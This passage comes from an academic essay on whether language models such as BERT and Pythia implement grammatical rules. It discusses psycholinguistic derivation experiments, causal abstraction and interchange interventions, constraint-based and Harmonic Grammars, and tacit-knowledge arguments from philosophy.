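Later results were less favourable. In 1966, Dan Slobin showed people pictures and asked whether a sentence described each one correctly. Passives took longer than actives only when either participant could have performed the action, as in "the boy was hit by the girl". People responded to "the flowers are being watered by the girl" as quickly as to the active version, although both passives involve the same transformation. In 1967, Fodor and Garrett reported that people understood "The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed" more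 easily than the same sentence without "first" and "tired", even though the version with adjectives had the longer derivation. The grammar of the time derived "the tired soldier" from something like "the soldier who was tired".

It was also unclear how to count the steps. Critics objected that Miller and McKean had missed a transformation, because making "the porter lost the key" negative also requires adding "did". Chomsky then moved negation into the deep structure in his 1965 theory, and Fortis explains that this made the same results defensible again, as a measure of the complexity of deep structures.

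Fodor, Bever and Garrett reviewed the evidence in a 1974 textbook and judged it inconclusive for transformations but much better for the structures that transformations relate. They proposed that people usually recover these structures with rules of thumb and use the grammar itself only when those fail. Other experiments also supported surface structures. In one that Phillips and Lewis mention, people judged how closely pairs of words in a sentence were related, and a statistical analysis of the judgments yielded a good approximation of the sentence's tree.

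Not everyone accepts that the theory failed. The linguistics blog Faculty of Language (2014) quotes Phillips's 1996 review of the experiments, which concluded that reinterpreting some of them "never amounted to a serious challenge" to the theory. Phillips and Lewis add that the early evidence from passives and from questions formed by moving the auxiliary was surprisingly good, and that nobody effectively overturned it. Some of the failures involved transformations that linguists have since abandoned, including the one that derived "the red house" from "the house that was red". But Phillips and Lewis do not say that the experiments confirmed the theory. They see little reason to expect the length of a sentence's derivation to be the main thing that makes it hard to understand, because so many other things do too.

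### A parallel machine

The theory's third assumption, that the parser performs one operation at a time, has nothing to do with grammar. Berwick and Weinberg show that dropping it can reconcile a transformational grammar with Slobin's results.

They use a parser designed by the computer scientist Mitchell Marcus, which can examine several neighbouring words or phrases at once. When "were" and "watered" are both in view, the parser recognises a passive. It can then attach the verb to the surface structure and place "the flowers" after the verb in the deep structure in the same step, so the passive takes no longer to parse than the active. This works because flowers do not water things, so the parser has not already made "the flowers" the deep subject. In "the boy was hit by the girl", however, the boy could be the one hitting, so the parser first makes "the boy" the deep subject and then needs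 extra time to retrieve it.

In 1973, Forster and Olbrei asked people to judge whether sentences were intelligible and grammatical. Unlike Slobin, they found that passives took longer even when only one participant in the event described could have performed the action. Berwick and Weinberg can account for this by assuming that the parser does not yet know which nouns make sense with which verbs. The same grammar thus fits two conflicting sets of results, depending on the parser that uses it. Reaction times therefore cannot refute the grammar, but they also provide little support for it. Bresnan's alternative, in which people look up a ready-made passive form of each verb, fits Slobin's results too. Berwick and Weinberg conclude that the evidence available at the time could not decide between the two grammars.

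They explain the general point with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. If the mind works like such a circuit, reaction time measures depth, but the number of steps in a derivation may correspond more closely to size, because a wider circuit can often do the same calculation faster. Faculty of Language agrees that the theory can fail for many reasons other than a fault in the grammar, and argues that a success would therefore be more informative than a failure.

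### Derivations in a transformer

A transformer is a wide, parallel machine of this kind. Each layer processes all positions in a text together, and every text passes through the same number of layers. Two sentences with the same number of tokens therefore go through the same sequence of calculations, however different their derivations are. One could infer from a transformer's processing time how many tokens it had read, but almost nothing about their grammar.

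Even if a network builds the subject and the verb phrase simultaneously, an investigator can change one and see whether the other changes. But each step has to leave a state that the investigator can change separately. When Marcus's parser attaches a verb and moves a noun phrase in a single operation, it is never in a state where it has done one and not the other. A network could combine steps in the same way, and an alignment with a variable for each step would then fail even if the network produced the correct tree.

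The fixed number of layers makes some combining unavoidable. With k prepositional phrases nested inside the subject, a derivation in the toy grammar has 2k + 3 rule applications. Built from the leaves to the root, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another has

2k + 2 steps.

For "the keys to the cabinet rust", k is 1, and the chain is the inner NP, the PP, the subject and S. If each layer can complete only one step of a chain, a network with 12 layers can build the whole tree for at most five nested phrases, and a network with 96 layers for at most 47. Processing the words in order does not help, because the activations in one layer depend only on those in lower layers, whichever words they belong to. A model can get around this limit when it generates text, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

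These figures assume one step per layer, which may well be false. They show that isomorphism cannot hold for every sentence of the grammar in a network of fixed depth. An investigator could still find a separate state for each step in short sentences and fewer states than steps in long ones.

Agreement itself needs only a short chain, in which grammatical number passes from the noun to the subject, the verb phrase and the verb, however many prepositional phrases there are. Attention can also carry the plural feature of "keys" directly to the position where the model predicts the verb, so a transformer could get the verb right without building the nodes in between.

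### A tree inside BERT

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that comes close to aligning a derivation with a network. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The sentence pairs came from MQNLI, an artificial dataset whose quantifiers ("every", "some", "no"), negations and modifiers make the correct answer hard to work out.

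The high-level model was the procedure that had produced the correct answers. It compares the premise and the hypothesis along a syntactic tree, starting with corresponding words and moving up to corresponding phrases. Each variable holds the logical relation between two corresponding parts. If the premise contains "happy baker" and the hypothesis contains "baker", the variable for that noun phrase has the value "entails". The model then combines this relation with those for the other phrases until it reaches the whole sentence. The variables are nodes of the tree and the arrows run from the leaves to the root, but the values concern meaning rather than grammatical category.

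Geiger and colleagues trained two networks on the task. BERT, which had already learned from ordinary text, answered 88.5% of the test questions correctly. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes words one after another, scored 46.3%. A network from earlier work whose connections had the shape of the tree scored 80.2%, so BERT did better without having that shape built in.

They then looked for one node at a time. To test the object noun phrase, for instance, they used interchange interventions in which the base and the source were each a pair of sentences. In one example, slightly simplified, the base pair contains "some happy baker" and "no baker", which contradict each other. If the intervention swaps in the reverse relation from the source, where the hypothesis's noun phrase entails the premise's, the answer should become neutral, because there can be some people even if there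 are no bakers.

For each node, Geiger and colleagues searched dozens of places in BERT, using 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly in each test. They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap between two members, in both directions, gave the answer the high-level model predicted. They also required at least one of these swaps to change the answer. The table shows the size of the largest group found for some nodes, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

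| Node | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 0.7 | 38.3 |
| Negation | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| Object adjective | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| Subject quantifier | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Verb phrase | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Subject noun phrase | 1.0 | 6.7 |

The best match for the object noun phrase was in BERT's fourth layer, above the position of the object's adjective in the premise. For 383 of the 1,000 examples, these activations behaved exactly as the relation between the two noun phrases does in the causal model. Probes would have been misleading, because they found information about this relation at nearly every place Geiger and colleagues examined, while the interventions worked at only a few.

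This is good evidence that BERT sometimes compares the object noun phrases separately and uses the result. The evidence for the tree as a whole is much weaker. The tree treats the subject and object noun phrases the same way, but the match for the subject was less than a fifth as large. Each test also used a model with only one intermediate variable, so no test checked whether one node influences the next as the tree requires. The groups for different nodes may also contain different examples.

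Geiger and colleagues tried rival models in which the variable for the object noun phrase depended on one or two fewer words, or on one more. The original did best every time, but sometimes only slightly. Adding the premise's subject noun, which does not belong in the object noun phrase, reduced the best group only from 38.3% to 37.2%. The LSTM is also a limited comparison, because it had not learned the task. A network that did as well as BERT by some other method would show more clearly how much of the match depends on the tree.

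The training also helped the networks learn the tree. Geiger and colleagues trained them to predict the relation between every pair of matching phrases, as well as between whole sentences. BERT may therefore have learned to treat the noun phrase as a unit because its training examples presented it as one.

### Sentences with different trees

Every MQNLI sentence follows one template: quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun. If a sentence has no word for a place, an empty marker fills it, and the network processes the marker like any other token. The object noun phrase is therefore always in the same position and all the sentences have the same tree, so the experiment needs only one set of variables.

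A grammar assigns different trees to different sentences. "The key rusts" has three rule applications, "The keys to the cabinet rust" has five, and each further prepositional phrase adds two. An investigator can't replace the prepositional phrase in the longer sentence with its value in the shorter one, because the shorter one has no prepositional phrase. Both sentences have a subject, but it covers two words in the shorter sentence and five in the longer one.

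One response is to use a separate causal model for each shape of tree and swap activations only between sentences of the same shape. This is easy to do, but a match for one shape implies nothing about the others. This approach therefore doesn't capture the grammar's usefulness, which comes from covering all the shapes with five rules.

Empty markers can extend a template to sentences of different shapes, up to some maximum length. No template covers every sentence, because the grammar allows unlimited nesting. Ordinary text also lacks these markers, so a language model would have to process input unlike anything in its training.

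The alignment could also vary from sentence to sentence, with the variable for the subject's number corresponding to the activations at the subject noun's position, wherever that is. The investigator would use the grammar to find that noun in each sentence before intervening. This test is worth running because the network can pass it only if its verb depends on the noun that the grammar selects. But because the investigator has already found the subject, success would not show how the network finds it or whether it builds a noun phrase in the process.

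To include that part of the process, the causal model needs variables that represent the shape of the tree. The CKY chart has a variable for every stretch of words, which is empty if the stretch forms no phrase. All sentences of the same length therefore share one set of variables, whose values represent the tree. The parse states of Eisape and colleagues also cover sentences of different structures. In both cases, a parser supplies the mechanism that selects the structure. A derivation does not include such a mechanism, so when the input is the words, an investigator who uses derivation steps as variables must also choose a parsing algorithm, unless they have fixed the tree beforehand.

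## Treating the grammar as constraints on representations

Parsers and derivations both add steps to a grammar. An investigator can avoid adding steps, and having to choose their order, by stating the grammar as a set of unordered constraints, each true or false of a given tree, as Pullum recommends. The investigator then asks whether the network's internal representations obey these constraints. But a network can obey a constraint in two senses, and much of the evidence for one does not support the other.

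### Satisfying a constraint and restoring it

Suppose an alignment translates a network's activations into labels for the nodes of a tree. Let C be the grammar's solution set, which contains every labelled tree that satisfies all the statements. The satisfaction claim is that the network's ordinary states all translate into members of C:

τ(Run(L_x)) is in C for every grammatical input x.

An investigator can test this claim by reading activations, without changing any of them.

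The repair claim is about causes. It holds that when an investigator changes one part of the representation, the rest adjusts so that the whole still satisfies the constraints:

τ(Run(L_i)) is in C for every intervention i on a single node.

A network can satisfy a constraint without being able to restore it after an intervention. For example, a network might read a noun's number twice, once to label the noun phrase and once to label the verb phrase. The two labels would match in every sentence. But if an investigator changed the noun phrase label for "keys" to singular, the verb phrase label would stay plural, because it depends only on the noun. A network that satisfies the constraint after every intervention must also satisfy it without one, because replacing a label with the same label is an intervention that changes nothing.

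The repair claim is too strong if taken literally, because C contains no tree with a singular subject whose noun is "keys". A fairer version exempts the constraint between the changed node and the input but requires all the others to hold, so the verb becomes "rusts". This exemption adds something to the grammar, as did choosing a direction for agreement.

Causal abstraction is stricter than the repair claim in that it requires a high-level model that determines which member of C results from each intervention. The repair claim allows any member.

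### Bubble sort without the steps

Geiger and colleagues show how abstraction can remove the steps from a causal model. Their example is bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list of numbers by going through it repeatedly. In each pass, it compares the first two numbers and swaps them if the larger one comes first, then does the same with the second and third numbers, and so on to the end of the list. The algorithm stops when a pass changes nothing. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3 after one pass and 1, 2, 3 after two.

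Geiger and colleagues remove the steps in stages:

1. They start with an acyclic causal model that has a row of variables for the list after each pass. Other variables hold the result of each comparison and the number that the algorithm is moving along the list. The model has infinitely many rows and positions, with a blank value for unused ones, so it can sort lists of any length.
2. They drop the comparisons and the moving numbers, so that each row depends directly on the row before it.
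3. They merge all the variables for one position, apart from the input, into a single variable whose value is that position's whole history. For the list 3, 2, 1, the history of the first position is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. These new variables depend on one another in a circle, because the histories have to fit together as one valid run.
4. They replace each history with the number on which it settles, which leaves 1, 2, 3.

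In their account of the example, the mechanisms of the final model simply map unsorted lists to sorted ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that any sorted list is a solution to this model. The two descriptions are compatible if only the first takes the input as given. A given input has only one correct sorted list. Without an input, the only requirement is that no number is larger than the next, so any sorted list is a solution.

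A constraint grammar works the same way. Every tree in C is a solution when no words are given, and adding the words leaves only the trees for that sentence. Bubble sort also shows that a process that runs in a strict order, as a transformer does, can have a more abstract description in which the variables constrain one another and have no order.

Geiger and colleagues do not discuss interventions on the final model, but it is easy to work some out by hand. Suppose an investigator holds the first position at 5 in every pass:

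| | Ordinary run | First position held at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After pass 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 5, 1, 3 |
| After pass 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 3, 5 |
| After pass 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 5, 5 |

The result is in order, so bubble sort restores this constraint. But the result contains none of the input numbers, which a sorting algorithm is supposed to keep.

The outcome also depends on what value the first position was held at earlier. If the investigator holds it at 9 for one pass and at 5 from then on, the list settles at 5, 5, 9. In a model that contains only the settled numbers, this intervention is the same as the earlier one, because both set the first position to 5. The model therefore cannot predict both outcomes, only that both lists will be in order. Similarly, a constraint grammar might correctly predict that the network restores the constraints without determining how.

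Interchange interventions raise another problem, because Geiger and colleagues define them only for acyclic models with inputs and outputs. A cyclic model with several solutions for the source input may have no single value to copy. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that following a cyclic system through time can sometimes make it acyclic. For bubble sort, this would bring back the separate passes, and the investigator would again be testing an algorithm.

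A transformer somewhat resembles bubble sort. Its layers correspond to the passes, and the column of vectors above a word corresponds to the history of a position. An investigator could merge each column into one variable. In BERT, which looks at the words on both sides, the columns could then depend on one another in a circle. In a model that predicts the next word, changing a later column can never cause a repair in an earlier one.

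A transformer may also stop before its representations have settled. Bubble sort can need n − 1 passes to sort n numbers, so 12 passes are guaranteed to sort only lists of up to 13. A 12-layer transformer has a similar limit on how often it can revise a representation. Its layers also have different weights, whereas bubble sort repeats the same procedure in every pass.

### Constraints that belong to no single variable

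An ordinary causal model attaches each equation to one variable, and setting that variable removes the equation. The grammar's agreement constraint is not attached to the subject or to the verb. The causal constraints models of Blom and colleagues, which earlier provided four versions of this constraint, are designed for such cases. Each constraint in them has three parts:

(f, c, A).

The constraint is f = c, where f is a function of the variables and c is a constant. A is the list of sets of variables whose values someone can fix while the constraint stays in force.

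In one of their examples, the supply of a product equals the demand for it, so f is supply minus demand and c is zero. The constraint still holds if someone sets the supply, the demand or both, but it fails if someone fixes the price, which does not appear in the equation. Something similar could happen in a language model if attention carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. If an investigator freezes what attention carries, the subject and the verb may no longer match, although the grammar mentions only the subject and the verb.

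Other constraints hold under every intervention. Blom and colleagues use the ideal gas law as an example, which relates the pressure and temperature of a gas in a fixed volume. If someone sets both to values that conflict with the law, a model with this constraint has no solution. An ordinary causal model would need two copies of the law, one as the mechanism for pressure and one for temperature, and it would wrongly allow the conflicting values.

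Agreement in a network can't be a law of this kind. An investigator can overwrite the activations for the subject and the verb so that one encodes singular and the other plural, and the network will still produce an output. The agreement constraint must therefore fail under some interventions, and finding out which ones requires experiments on the network.

Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model can fully describe a simple enzyme reaction that an ordinary causal model cannot. In this reaction, the final concentrations depend on the starting amounts under some interventions but not under others. However, causal constraints models do not yet have the intuitive diagrams of ordinary causal models. In addition, Geiger and colleagues define causal abstraction only for models with one mechanism per variable, so an investigator would have to extend the definition before using a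 causal constraints model as the high-level model.

### Harmonic Grammar

Harmonic Grammar is the clearest worked example of a network that restores constraints. Each constraint has a strength, and a structure's harmony is a total score for how well it meets them all. A toy version in *Harmonic Grammar in a DisCo Model of Meaning* (2016) has two constraints, each of strength 1: a sentence consists of a noun followed by a verb, and S is at the top of the tree. "John runs" meets both constraints and scores 2. "Runs John" meets only the second and scores 1.

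Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990), in *Harmonic Grammar*, derive such scores from the workings of a network. They define the harmony of a pattern of activity as

harmony = Σ a_i w_ij a_j, summed over all pairs of units i and j,

where a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ij is the weight of the connection between units i and j. A positive weight raises harmony when two units are active together, and a negative weight lowers it.

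This theory represents a phrase as a pattern of activity across many units. The pattern combines a vector for the phrase with a vector for its role in the tree, such as "left child of S". The pattern for a whole tree is the sum of the patterns for its parts. Because the formula multiplies activations in pairs, the harmony of a tree is a sum of contributions from single parts and pairs of parts. Each pair gives what Legendre and colleagues call a soft rule: if a structure contains both parts, add a certain amount to its harmony.

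In networks of this kind, units change their activations in ways that raise harmony until no unit can raise it further. In causal terms, each variable's mechanism sets it to the value with the highest harmony, given the values of the others. The resulting causal model is cyclic, and its solutions are the states in which changing any one variable would not raise harmony.

Three units are enough to show how such a network deals with agreement in "the keys rust". Let n, s and v be the number of the noun, the subject and the verb, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Two connections with positive strengths p and q give

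harmony = p·n·s + q·s·v.

The input noun is plural. Harmony is highest, at p + q, when the subject and verb are plural too. If an investigator holds the subject at singular, the verb also becomes singular, because agreeing with the subject raises the second term from −q to q. If the investigator holds the verb at singular instead, the subject has to disagree with either the noun or the verb. It stays plural if p is greater than q and becomes singular if q is greater than p.

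The plain grammar does not specify which condition an intervention suspends. In a Harmonic Grammar, constraints have strengths, so when two of them conflict, the intervention suspends the weaker one.

Smolensky's *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages* shows how to convert the rewriting rules of any context-free grammar into constraints on single nodes and on the links between a node and its children. Checking one link at a time would miss a clash between a singular subject and a plural verb phrase, because each is a permitted child of S. Smolensky avoids this by adding a separate symbol for each branching rule. The toy grammar would get one symbol, say S1, for a plural subject with a plural verb phrase, and another for a singular subject with a singular verb phrase.

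In this system, each node subtracts one point for every link it should have, and each legal link adds two, one for each end. An S at the top of the tree adds one point, since it has no parent. If the grammar lists "rust" directly as a verb phrase, as it did for the CKY parser, the tree for "the keys rust" has ten nodes and nine links. The nodes subtract 19 points, the links add 18, and the S adds one, so the total is zero. Every legal tree scores zero, and every other tree scores less.

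"The keys rusts" has no legal tree. If S1 has a plural subject and a singular verb phrase, the link between S1 and the verb phrase adds no harmony, and the tree scores −2. If the verb phrase is plural instead, the tree still scores −2, because the link between the verb phrase and "rusts" is illegal. Smolensky leaves the search for the tree with the highest harmony to the parser, so the grammar is still declarative.

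Such a grammar could be a causal abstraction of a network that always reached the highest harmony available. Legendre and colleagues require a mapping between the network's patterns and the grammar's structures that preserves harmony, at least approximately. If the highest-harmony state of such a network always corresponded to a structure, holding one part of the structure fixed would have the same result in the network and the grammar. The grammar would need only one addition, the principle that processing maximises harmony. In practice, a network can get stuck in a state that no small change improves, although a better one exists. Legendre and colleagues acknowledge that perfect maximisation is an idealisation.

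Legendre and colleagues mainly applied their model to French sentences with intransitive verbs. It correctly predicted the acceptability of all but two of 760 sentence types. But they fitted the strengths of the constraints to these data and did not simulate the underlying network. The result supports weighted constraints as a description of speakers' judgments, but it does not test the satisfaction claim or the repair claim.

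*Augmenting Compositional Models for Knowledge Base Completion Using Gradient Representations* (2018), which applies similar ideas to databases of facts, describes a network that settles, reaching its best state only in the limit of infinite computation time. A transformer instead computes each layer once and then stops, and later layers cannot correct earlier ones. This does not completely rule out harmony maximisation, because Legendre and colleagues point out that harmony also rises with each update in some feed-forward networks. A transformer might therefore end in states that satisfy the constraints well, but after an intervention it could repair only the parts it has yet to compute.

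### Tree distances inside BERT

The best-known evidence that transformers represent syntactic trees comes from two probes that Hewitt and Manning developed in 2019. As *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) explains, both apply a linear transformation to a model's activations. One predicts each word's depth in the tree, and the other predicts the number of links between two words. For instance, in "the keys to the cabinet rust", "cabinet" is next to "rust", but in a tree that connects words directly, it is three links away, by way of "to" and "keys". "Keys" is only one link from "rust".

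The success of these probes supports the satisfaction claim, but only indirectly. A probe's score measures how often it finds the correct tree, but a network that assigned a wrong tree could still satisfy every constraint if the grammar permitted that tree. Checking whether the grammar permits the wrong trees would be more informative. Like other probes, these probes provide no evidence for the repair claim.

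Tucker and colleagues used such probes to change a model's representations. They gave BERT ambiguous sentences with a missing word to predict, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The word should be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They adjusted BERT's activations in small steps until, according to a probe, they matched the syntax tree for one of the two readings as closely as possible, and then let the remaining layers predict the word. They tested 243 sentences of this kind and 60 of another, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran".

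Standard BERT appeared to use this syntactic information, since its predictions depended on which tree Tucker and colleagues had imposed. They also tested a version of BERT further trained to answer questions, giving it items like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" The probes worked well on this version too, but it did not appear to use the syntactic information in its answers. The results for this version therefore provide evidence for the satisfaction claim but not for the repair claim.

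The result for standard BERT supports part of the repair claim, because the verb's number followed the change in structure. But the procedure pushed all the sentence's vectors towards the chosen tree together, which left only the missing word for BERT to adjust. The experiment therefore could not show whether BERT would repair the rest of the tree after a change to one node.

### Agreement and filler–gap dependencies

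Later experiments made smaller changes. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction in a network's activations carries a particular piece of information. In its simplest form, the intervention replaces the vector b at one position with

b + (s·a − b·a)a,

where s is the vector at the corresponding position for the source input, and a is the learned direction. The new vector matches the source along a and the base in every direction at right angles to a. The investigator leaves the network's weights alone and trains only a, so that the network makes the prediction that fits the source.

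In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared this method with others on a range of linguistic tasks and found that it performed best. They included control tasks to make the comparison fairer, because a method that learns from examples has an advantage over one that doesn't. They also studied how two dependencies develop during a model's training, one between words such as "ever" and the negative word they usually need earlier in the sentence, and the other between a filler and a gap.

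In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so no object follows the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty object position the gap. "I know that the man liked him" has neither. One can state this as a constraint of the same form as agreement: the clause has a gap exactly when it has a filler.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models treat seven constructions with gaps in the same way. These included several kinds of question, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked". They learned a direction from one construction, or from six of the seven, and applied it to the others. For example, the base is "I know that the man liked" and the source has "who" instead of "that". A successful intervention makes the model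 assign more probability to a full stop and less to "him".

They tested three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and found similar results. They tested the smallest on 400 sentences per construction and intervened at every layer and at each position from the filler onwards. In sentences with one clause, the effect carried over to other constructions with gaps significantly better than to either of two controls, at every position. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used ordinary verbs with and without objects, where the correct continuation was again a full stop or an object but there was no filler. Because the effect carried over less well to this second control, the directions were not simply making full stops more likely.

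This resembles the test of moving a noun phrase from one role to another. If a direction learned from questions also works in other constructions, the network probably uses partly the same representation for questions and those constructions. That result would support a grammar with one general constraint over one with a separate constraint for each construction.

But the transfer was uneven in ways the constraint does not predict. It was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing, as from "who" to "what", even within the same construction. Common constructions tended to transfer better to others, and rare ones tended to benefit more from transfer. Relative clauses, the most common of the seven constructions, were an exception and transferred rather poorly. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to grammatical differences between relative clauses and the rarer constructions.

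The distance between filler and gap also mattered. In "I know who the woman said that the man liked", the gap is one clause further from the filler than in a single-clause example. Directions learned from single clauses worked on the first few words of such sentences, became much weaker at the first verb, and recovered by the last verb. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model has no evidence of a second clause until it reaches a verb like "said". If the network had stored the fact that a gap must come later in the same form at every position, the directions should not have weakened.

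Boguraev and colleagues consider whether the results are uneven because the models have a noisy version of the human rule or because the rule is fuzzy in people too. They leave open how systematic a behaviour must be to count as following a rule. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models learn these dependencies, interprets their results as evidence that the constructions share a representation but contribute to it unequally.

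These experiments are relevant to the repair claim because changing one end of a dependency altered the model's predictions at the other. But Boguraev and colleagues scored only one continuation for each intervention. And because they measured how far the probabilities shifted, a strong effect does not guarantee that the repaired continuation became the more likely one.

### Changing one node and checking everything that depends on it

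The repair claim predicts that when one node changes, everything that depends on it will change too. In English, the number of the subject affects more than the next verb:

- "The keys behind the cabinet **rust**" or "**rusts**"
- "The keys behind the cabinet fell and **were** lost" or "**was** lost"
- "The keys behind the cabinet lost **their** shine" or "**its** shine"

An investigator could learn a direction for number at the word "keys", using only sentences of the first kind, and then use it to make the subject singular in new sentences of all three kinds. The verbs "fell" and "lost" are useful because they have the same form in the singular and the plural. If the text already contained "rust", the network could take the number from that verb instead of the subject.

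The investigator should also check words that the intervention should not affect. In "The keys behind the cabinet fell, and the porter was angry", making the first subject singular should have no effect on "was". An intervention that made singular words more likely everywhere would pass the other tests but fail this one.

The three dependents should be scored together. Suppose each takes the new number in 90% of the sentences. If the network handles them separately and they fail independently, all three will be right in only about 73% of sentences. If they all depend on one representation of the subject's number, they should tend to succeed or fail together, and all three could be right in as many as 90%. Separate averages for each dependent would not show this difference.

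A failed repair would be harder to interpret, because the word "keys" is still in the text and the network could get the plural from an earlier layer that the investigator has not changed. To reduce this risk, the investigator could change the grammatical number in several layers at once, much like holding a position fixed in every pass of bubble sort.

Even if all three dependents changed number with the subject, a causal model in which number passes from the subject to them would explain the result as well as a constraint would. The constraint differs from that model only if changing a dependent's number also changes the subject's. This cannot happen in a model that predicts the next word, but it could in BERT. An investigator could hide both the noun and the verb in "The ___ behind the cabinet ___ old", make BERT's representation of the verb singular, and see whether "key" becomes more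 likely than "keys". If changing the noun affects the verb but not the reverse, the agreement constraint describes BERT only if a direction is added to it.

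## Rules as lasting states of the network rather than steps in a computation

A language model computes new activations for each text, so those representing a subject or verb phrase in one text do not carry over to the next. But a rule of grammar applies to every sentence. The fourth proposal is therefore to look for each rule in something that lasts from one sentence to the next, leaving open when and in what order the network uses the rules. The proposal originated in philosophy, in the question of what it could mean for speakers to know rules they cannot state.

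### One hundred sentences and twenty states

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins a predicate to a name, so the language has 100 sentences. If a is John's name and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories that are right about every sentence. One is a list of 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The other has 21 axioms, of which ten specify what the names refer to and ten specify what the predicates are true of. The last is a rule of combination, by which a sentence is true if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to.

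Evans thought that a speaker could know the 21-axiom theory rather than the list, although not in the way people know ordinary facts. A belief that something is poisonous can serve many purposes. In Wright's examples, a person might avoid the substance, keep it away from the family, or take small daily doses to build up resistance. But a speaker uses knowledge of an axiom only to speak and understand the language. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) quotes a passage in which Evans made the same point about syntactic rules.

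He called such knowledge tacit and explained it through dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows that a refers to John if the speaker has a disposition of this form:

for any predicate Φ and any condition Ψ, if the speaker tacitly knows that Φ is true of exactly the things that are Ψ, and hears Φa, then the speaker will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John is Ψ.

The definition for predicates is the same with the roles exchanged. On its own this would not separate the two theories, because speakers who know either one make the same judgments. Evans therefore required a lasting state behind each disposition, which causes the judgments. The theories then make different claims about the speaker:

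| | List of 100 axioms | 21-axiom theory |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting states | 100 | 20 |
| States that help explain each sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Sentences that each state helps explain | 1 | 10 |

This requirement is causal, but it doesn't specify an algorithm. The speaker could process the name first, the predicate first, or both together. Christopher Peacocke's related view, that a grammar states the information a mechanism draws on, also leaves the steps unspecified.

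### Acquisition, loss and revision

Evans proposed inferring a speaker's states from how the speaker gains and loses the ability to understand sentences. Suppose someone learns the ten sentences about John and the ten about baldness, 19 in all because "John is bald" is in both groups. These sentences contain every word in the language. If the speaker then understands the other 81 sentences without further teaching, a list of sentences is a poor description of what the speaker learned. Similarly, damage to the state for "John" should make the speaker lose all ten sentences about John, and damage to the states for both "John" and "bald" should make the speaker lose all 19.

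Evans regarded a full account of the speaker's neurophysiology as decisive. Wright disagrees, because he thinks patterns of acquisition and loss would determine which neurophysiological account to accept. Neural networks partly support Wright. Researchers can read every weight in a network, but the weights are not already divided into states, so researchers need experiments to find out which weights work together.

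Martin Davies added evidence about how speakers revise their understanding, to distinguish the 21-axiom theory from one with 20 axioms. The 20-axiom theory has no separate rule of combination because each predicate's axiom covers what happens when a name joins it. Suppose speakers begin to use sentences of this language to deny what they used to assert, so that Fa now means that John is not bald. Someone with a separate rule of combination could adapt by revising that rule, which would change the meaning of all 100 sentences, but someone without one would have to revise each of the ten predicates.

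The pattern in which a speaker loses sentences can be misleading on its own, as Davies showed with an imaginary speaker whose brain stores the meanings of all 100 sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient feed the grid, and a supply failure can erase the meanings of the ten sentences that share a word. This speaker loses sentences in exactly the pattern that the 21-axiom theory predicts, despite having only memorised the list. The supply lines are common causes, but they are not sensitive to the information in the cells.

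The example shows why ablation, which means disabling part of a network, for instance by setting its output to zero, can mislead. If disabling one component ruins agreement for every verb, the component may contain the agreement rule, or it may only do something the rule needs, such as keeping activations at a workable size. Revision is harder to pass by accident, because the investigator has to change the rule into a different rule, not just break it. But the blog post asks why revision could not mislead too, and points out that Davies gave no full account of what makes a causal structure informational. It concludes that tacit knowledge "isn't any form of knowledge". That may be right about the word, but a causal test of a rule does not depend on whether we call the rule knowledge.

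### The missing state for the rule of combination

Evans's criterion assigns only 20 states to a theory with 21 axioms. Wright explains that a speaker with the right dispositions for names and predicates already understands every sentence that joins them, so a state corresponding to the rule of combination would add nothing. Yet the theory needs that rule, because the other 20 axioms alone imply nothing about any sentence.

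This is a serious gap for a competence grammar. Evans's states belong to individual words, but all five rules of the toy grammar are about how categories combine, and none refers to a particular noun or verb. One could move the information in the rules into the entries for words, as combinatory grammars largely do, so that the entry for "rust" requires a plural subject. The criterion would then apply, but to a different grammar, with one state per verb and no general rule of agreement.

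Davies's later formulation does better because it starts from patterns instead of words. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes it as a condition called causal systematicity. A process is causally systematic relative to a pattern if one component of the system, a "causal common factor", mediates all the transitions from input to output that share the pattern. A network that had memorised each transition separately would fail the condition even if its outputs were the same. The pattern can be as general as "a plural verb follows a plural subject", so a rule of combination can have its own state.

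The component must be smaller than the whole network. A transformer uses all its layers on every text, so its complete set of weights mediates every transition and would satisfy the condition for any pattern. A useful claim would identify a part of the network that matters much more for agreement than for anything else.

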